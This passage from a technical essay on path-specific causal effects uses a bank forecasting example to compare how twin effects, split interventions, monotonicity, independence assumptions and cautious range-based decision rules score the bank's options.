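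The twin effect can be zero even when the path carries an effect. In the bank example, the readers' response matches the twin's half the time with or without a forecast, so the twin effect is zero for both forecasts. But the original effect along that path is zero for one forecast and −1 for the other. Adding the 0.1 for publishing makes either forecast look better than withholding, so the system publishes, just as it does with the simple random draw.

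Le and colleagues studied how often twin effects misrepresent the original, "natural" effects. They simulated a treatment that affects an outcome along four paths, using 320 parameter settings in each scenario. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two kinds of effect ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. (The highest figure in the paper's abstract is 56%.) The effects had opposite signs in 8.1% to 27.5% of settings for the path through the witness alone, and in 18.4% to 36.7% for the path through both the witness and the mediator.

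Rankings disagreed more often as the correlation between the witness's values with and without treatment became more negative. This correlation is part of the coupling, so researchers can't measure it to find out whether disagreement is likely in their case. In Model I, readers' responses to forecast 2 and to no forecast have a correlation of −1. The simulations don't show how often real studies would go wrong, because Le and colleagues didn't choose the parameters to match any particular application. Some disagreements were also small. When both the witness and the outcome were binary, effects with opposite signs typically differed by less than 0.05.

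Le and colleagues also derive limits, which researchers can calculate from data, on the difference between the two kinds of effect. One limit is a minimum for the combined error on the two paths through the witness. In the bank example this minimum is 0, although the error for one of the forecasts is as large as 1. A separate measure of how strongly the witness links the two paths is also 0 in this example, and it didn't predict disagreements in the simulations.

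*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) makes a related substitution on the other side of the comparison. It keeps the real world as it is and recomputes the variables along the chosen path with fresh noise. For the bank, the opinion would be the one readers actually formed without a forecast, and the response would come from a new draw of the mood. Gong and Zhu present it as an advantage that their effects are identifiable even when there is a recanting witness. But the bank's designers wanted to compare the readers' response with those same readers' opinion, and the new draw breaks the link between the two.

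The substitution makes no difference if the score doesn't depend on how response and opinion combine. Le and colleagues prove that twin effects and natural effects coincide when the outcome is linear and the witness and mediator don't interact. Suppose the bank's designers gave one point when readers buy and another when they think well of the company. The path-specific score would then depend only on how often each happens, so experiments would determine it. But the designers would be rewarding purchases rather than agreement between what readers do and what they would have thought.

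### Sending different outputs along different paths

Sometimes designers can produce the missing combination by showing a forecast to one part of the world and hiding it from another. Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate this in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* with software that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that the software penalises certain car colours, but colour may also be related to speed. They want to know what the software would do if a blue car looked red but moved in the same way. So they recolour the car in the video, which changes the colour the software receives but not the car's speed.

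Researchers can similarly change the name on a job application or edit part of the text given to a language model. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual distribution realizable if one can draw samples from it through physical actions like these. Realizability differs from identifiability, which concerns whether one can calculate the distribution from other kinds of data.

Splitting the output works in the single-step version of the bank example, where readers form their opinion directly from the forecast. Unless the designers assumed independent noise, forecast 1 could score anything from 0.4 to 1.0. Suppose that a trading program makes each reader's purchases. On some mornings, the bank sends forecast 1 to the programs and shows the readers a blank page. The bank can then observe the response to the forecast and the opinion without it on the same morning, and count how often they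 match. If they match on 70% of mornings, forecast 1 scores 0.8, and the designers don't need to assume independence across worlds. They do need to be sure that readers don't learn what their programs bought before forming an opinion.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives an invented example in which a split overcomes a hidden common cause. Researchers test ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and give trial participants access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People outside the trial choose whether to take the drug and have no access to the clinic. The researchers want to know how people would fare if they made the same choice about the drug but could also use the clinic.

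The data from inside and outside the trial don't answer this, because people inclined to accept treatment are more likely both to take the drug and to use the clinic. But the researchers could open a clinic to people outside the trial and observe the result. People would have to decide about the drug before hearing of the clinic, or the clinic might change their decision. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* adds that further interventions on the variables wouldn't have helped if the obstacle had been a recanting witness.

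A recanting witness is the obstacle in the main version of the bank example, because scoring forecast 2 requires the readers' response both to forecast 2 and to no forecast. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if a person or other unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once, even an experimenter who can set every arrow separately can't sample a counterfactual that requires one variable under two different conditions. The bank could perhaps deceive readers about what they had bought, so that their opinion responded to an invented purchase. But it wouldn't know which purchase to invent, because that depends on what these readers would have done without the forecast.

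The assumption is reasonable for people, whose state changes after they read a forecast, but it doesn't hold for a program that engineers can restore to an earlier state and rerun with the same random numbers. If programs made the purchases and formed the opinions, the bank could run them twice and calculate the original score directly.

A more modest approach divides the forecast into parts, as nicotine-free cigarettes separate nicotine from everything else in smoking. Statisticians say the parts have separable effects if data from people who received all or none of them are enough to predict what each part would do alone. When the variables have no hidden common causes, the data are enough as long as no variable responds directly to more than one part.

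Suppose the bank's forecast consists of a number and a commentary. If the number directly affects only purchases and the commentary directly affects only opinions, the bank can predict the result of publishing the number alone. It can later check the prediction by publishing only the number on randomly chosen mornings.

If readers consider both parts when deciding whether to buy, the prediction fails. The bank can still run the trial, but it would measure the response to a new product, the number alone, which differs from both the response to the full forecast and the response to silence. The original score would remain undetermined. Edge interventions, which Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen studied, go further and assign a separate value to each arrow leaving the output. They don't help with a recanting witness either, because the conflicting values have to reach it through the same arrow.

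In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) treat such splits as actions an agent can choose. They remove actions that duplicate others or can't be best, while keeping at least one optimal action. They also require a list of what the agent can physically do, because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even if an experimenter can't carry it out. For the bank, one such action would be sending a forecast only to trading programs. If this worked well, the bank could adopt it permanently and influence purchases without exposing readers to the forecast, but it would have to withhold from people information that it gives to their software.

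### Assuming more about the readers

An assumption that restricts the possible couplings can determine the original score without changing the objective. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives monotonicity as an example. For the bank, monotonicity would mean that a forecast never turns a buyer into a non-buyer.

Monotonicity is a stronger assumption than it sounds. In Models I and II, half of the responses are purchases whatever the bank publishes. If the forecasts stop nobody from buying, they can't persuade anybody to buy either, because the share of purchases would then rise above half. Monotonicity therefore implies that the forecasts change no response, so the system publishes, as it does under a preserved order.

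When forecasts do change the total, monotonicity allows them to affect some mornings. In the earlier example, the share rose on 30 mornings in 100 without the forecast and on 80 with it. Monotonicity selects coupling A, in which the forecast never prevents a rise. A decrease in the total would have refuted the assumption, but the increase doesn't confirm it, because coupling B has the same totals and includes 20 mornings on which the forecast prevents a rise.

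Designers could justify monotonicity with a theory of how readers decide. Suppose each reader estimates what the share is worth and buys if the estimate exceeds the price. If a favourable forecast raises every reader's estimate, it can only turn non-buyers into buyers. But some readers may take a bank's favourable forecast as a sign that the share is already overpriced. Data on the same readers over many mornings could reveal these contrarians if their habits last.

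Another common assumption is that each function is bijective, or one-to-one, in its noise, so that anyone who knows a variable's causes and its value can work out the noise. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) showed that counterfactuals are identifiable in several classes of bijective model under further conditions. Bijectivity alone is not enough here, because Models I and II are both bijective. In both models, the readers' response to any output determines which mood they were in, but the models differ in which mood goes with which response. The designers would also have to assume that a purchase indicates the same mood after every output, which again makes both forecasts score 1.1. With more than two moods, a response that is only "buy" or "don't buy" can't be one-to-one in the mood.

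If the designers instead assume that responses to different outputs are independent, each forecast scores 0.6, as it did when the opinion was drawn at random. But withholding still scores 1, so the system withholds, whereas it published with the random draw. A designer who compared only the forecast scores could easily confuse the two methods.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* characterises the counterfactual distributions that are possible when the noise terms of different variables are independent. Apart from technical conditions, designers can choose a coupling for each variable's responses separately and combine these choices along the graph. Independent responses and order-preserving responses are both allowed, so a designer needs a reason beyond the graph's structure to choose between them.

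Independence would be justified if a reader's decision under each possible output depended on a separate, unrelated chance event. Software that draws a new random number for each output behaves this way, and engineers can check its code. People have lasting inclinations, so it is more plausible to assume independence only among readers with similar inclinations.

For example, suppose half the readers are habitual buyers, who buy on 90% of mornings whatever the bank publishes, and the rest buy on 10%. If responses are independent within each group, a reader's response to a forecast matches their response to no forecast with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each forecast then scores 0.92, still less than the score of 1 for withholding. This result holds only if no unrecorded trait makes some habitual buyers more consistent than others.

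### Choosing cautiously within a range

Designers who don't want to make such assumptions can calculate the range of values compatible with the data. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives a formula that Robins and Richardson derived for the limits of this range in the simplest mediation problem with yes-or-no variables. In the earlier smoking example, the formula that assumed cross-world independence gave a heart attack rate of 5.8%. Without this assumption, the rate could be anything from 0% to 14%.

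The upper limit is the sum of the 10% of people who would have a heart attack as smokers with high blood pressure and the 4% who would have one as smokers without it. At worst, everyone in the first group would have had high blood pressure after quitting, and nobody in the second group would have. At best, the reverse is true and nobody has a heart attack. Farquhar and colleagues mention that milder assumptions could sometimes bound their objective too, but they don't calculate any limits.

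In the bank example, each forecast scores between 0.1 and 1.1, and withholding scores exactly 1. Two well-known rules can guide the choice when the probabilities within a range are unknown. The worst-case rule picks the output whose lowest possible score is highest. Minimax regret picks the output whose largest possible shortfall from the best available output is smallest.

| Output | Lowest possible score | Largest possible regret |
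|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 1 | 0.1 |
| Forecast 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the system withholds, the most it can lose is the 0.1 for publishing. If it publishes forecast 1 and Model II is true, it scores 0.1 when forecast 2 would have scored 1.1. The system therefore withholds under both rules. Neither rule requires probabilities for the two models, whereas averaging over a prior does.

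The rules can give different answers when publishing is worth more. Suppose the bank has prepared only one forecast and the bonus for publishing is 0.6. Publishing then scores between 0.6 and 1.6, while withholding scores 1. The worst-case rule still selects withholding, because 1 is more than 0.6. Minimax regret selects publishing, because publishing could score at most 0.4 less than withholding, whereas withholding could score 0.6 less than publishing.

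Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang apply this approach to medicine in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022). A doctor who follows the principle "do no harm" considers it worse to kill a patient who would have survived than to fail to save one who would have died. The value of a treatment then depends on how each patient's outcomes with and without treatment are paired, so data can't determine it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the range of possible values and look for the decision rule with the smallest maximum loss relative to an alternative policy.

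Unequal weights cause the difficulty. Suppose a treatment raises the number of survivors from 60 to 70 in every 100 patients. If it kills h patients who would otherwise have survived, it must save 10 + h others. When a death caused and a life saved count equally, the net benefit is 10 lives whatever h is. When a death caused counts double, the benefit is (10 + h) − 2h = 10 − h. Since h can be anything from 0 to 30, the benefit lies between 10 and −20. Treating could therefore be up to 20 worse than not treating, while not treating could be at most 10 worse than treating. A doctor who minimises maximum regret would withhold the treatment, even though it raises the average survival rate.

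Caution has a similar drawback for the bank. If the forecasts change nobody's response, the system gives up 0.1 every morning and never learns that it could have published safely. The bank would have little use for a system that almost always withheld its forecasts.

Both rules also favour the default output, because it is the only one whose score doesn't depend on the coupling. The designers compare readers' response to the default with the opinion formed under the same default, so only one world is involved. If the designers had chosen forecast 2 as the default, it would score 1.1 in every model, and a cautious system would always publish it. Caution therefore protects readers only if the default is harmless.

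Better information about readers can narrow the range enough to make publishing acceptable. For the habitual buyers and the other readers described above, with purchase rates of 90% and 10%, each forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.1, so the system still withholds under both rules. If the rates were 97% and 3%, the range would be 1.04 to 1.1. Either forecast would then be better than withholding under every possible coupling, so the system could publish without assuming monotonicity or independence.

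The table compares the methods in the original bank example, where moods are new each morning and the bank knows nothing else about its readers.

| Method | Withhold | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | What the system does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the opinion at random | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Publishes either forecast | It no longer compares readers with themselves |
| Send different outputs along different paths | 1 | Not measurable | Not measurable | Cannot compare the outputs | It fails when one response is needed under two outputs |
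| Assume forecasts never stop anybody from buying | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Publishes either forecast | If the assumption is wrong, a forecast may score only 0.1 |
| Assume responses to different outputs are independent | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Withholds | It ignores readers' lasting inclinations |
| Accept the range and choose cautiously | 1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | Withholds | It may reject useful forecasts and relies on a safe default |
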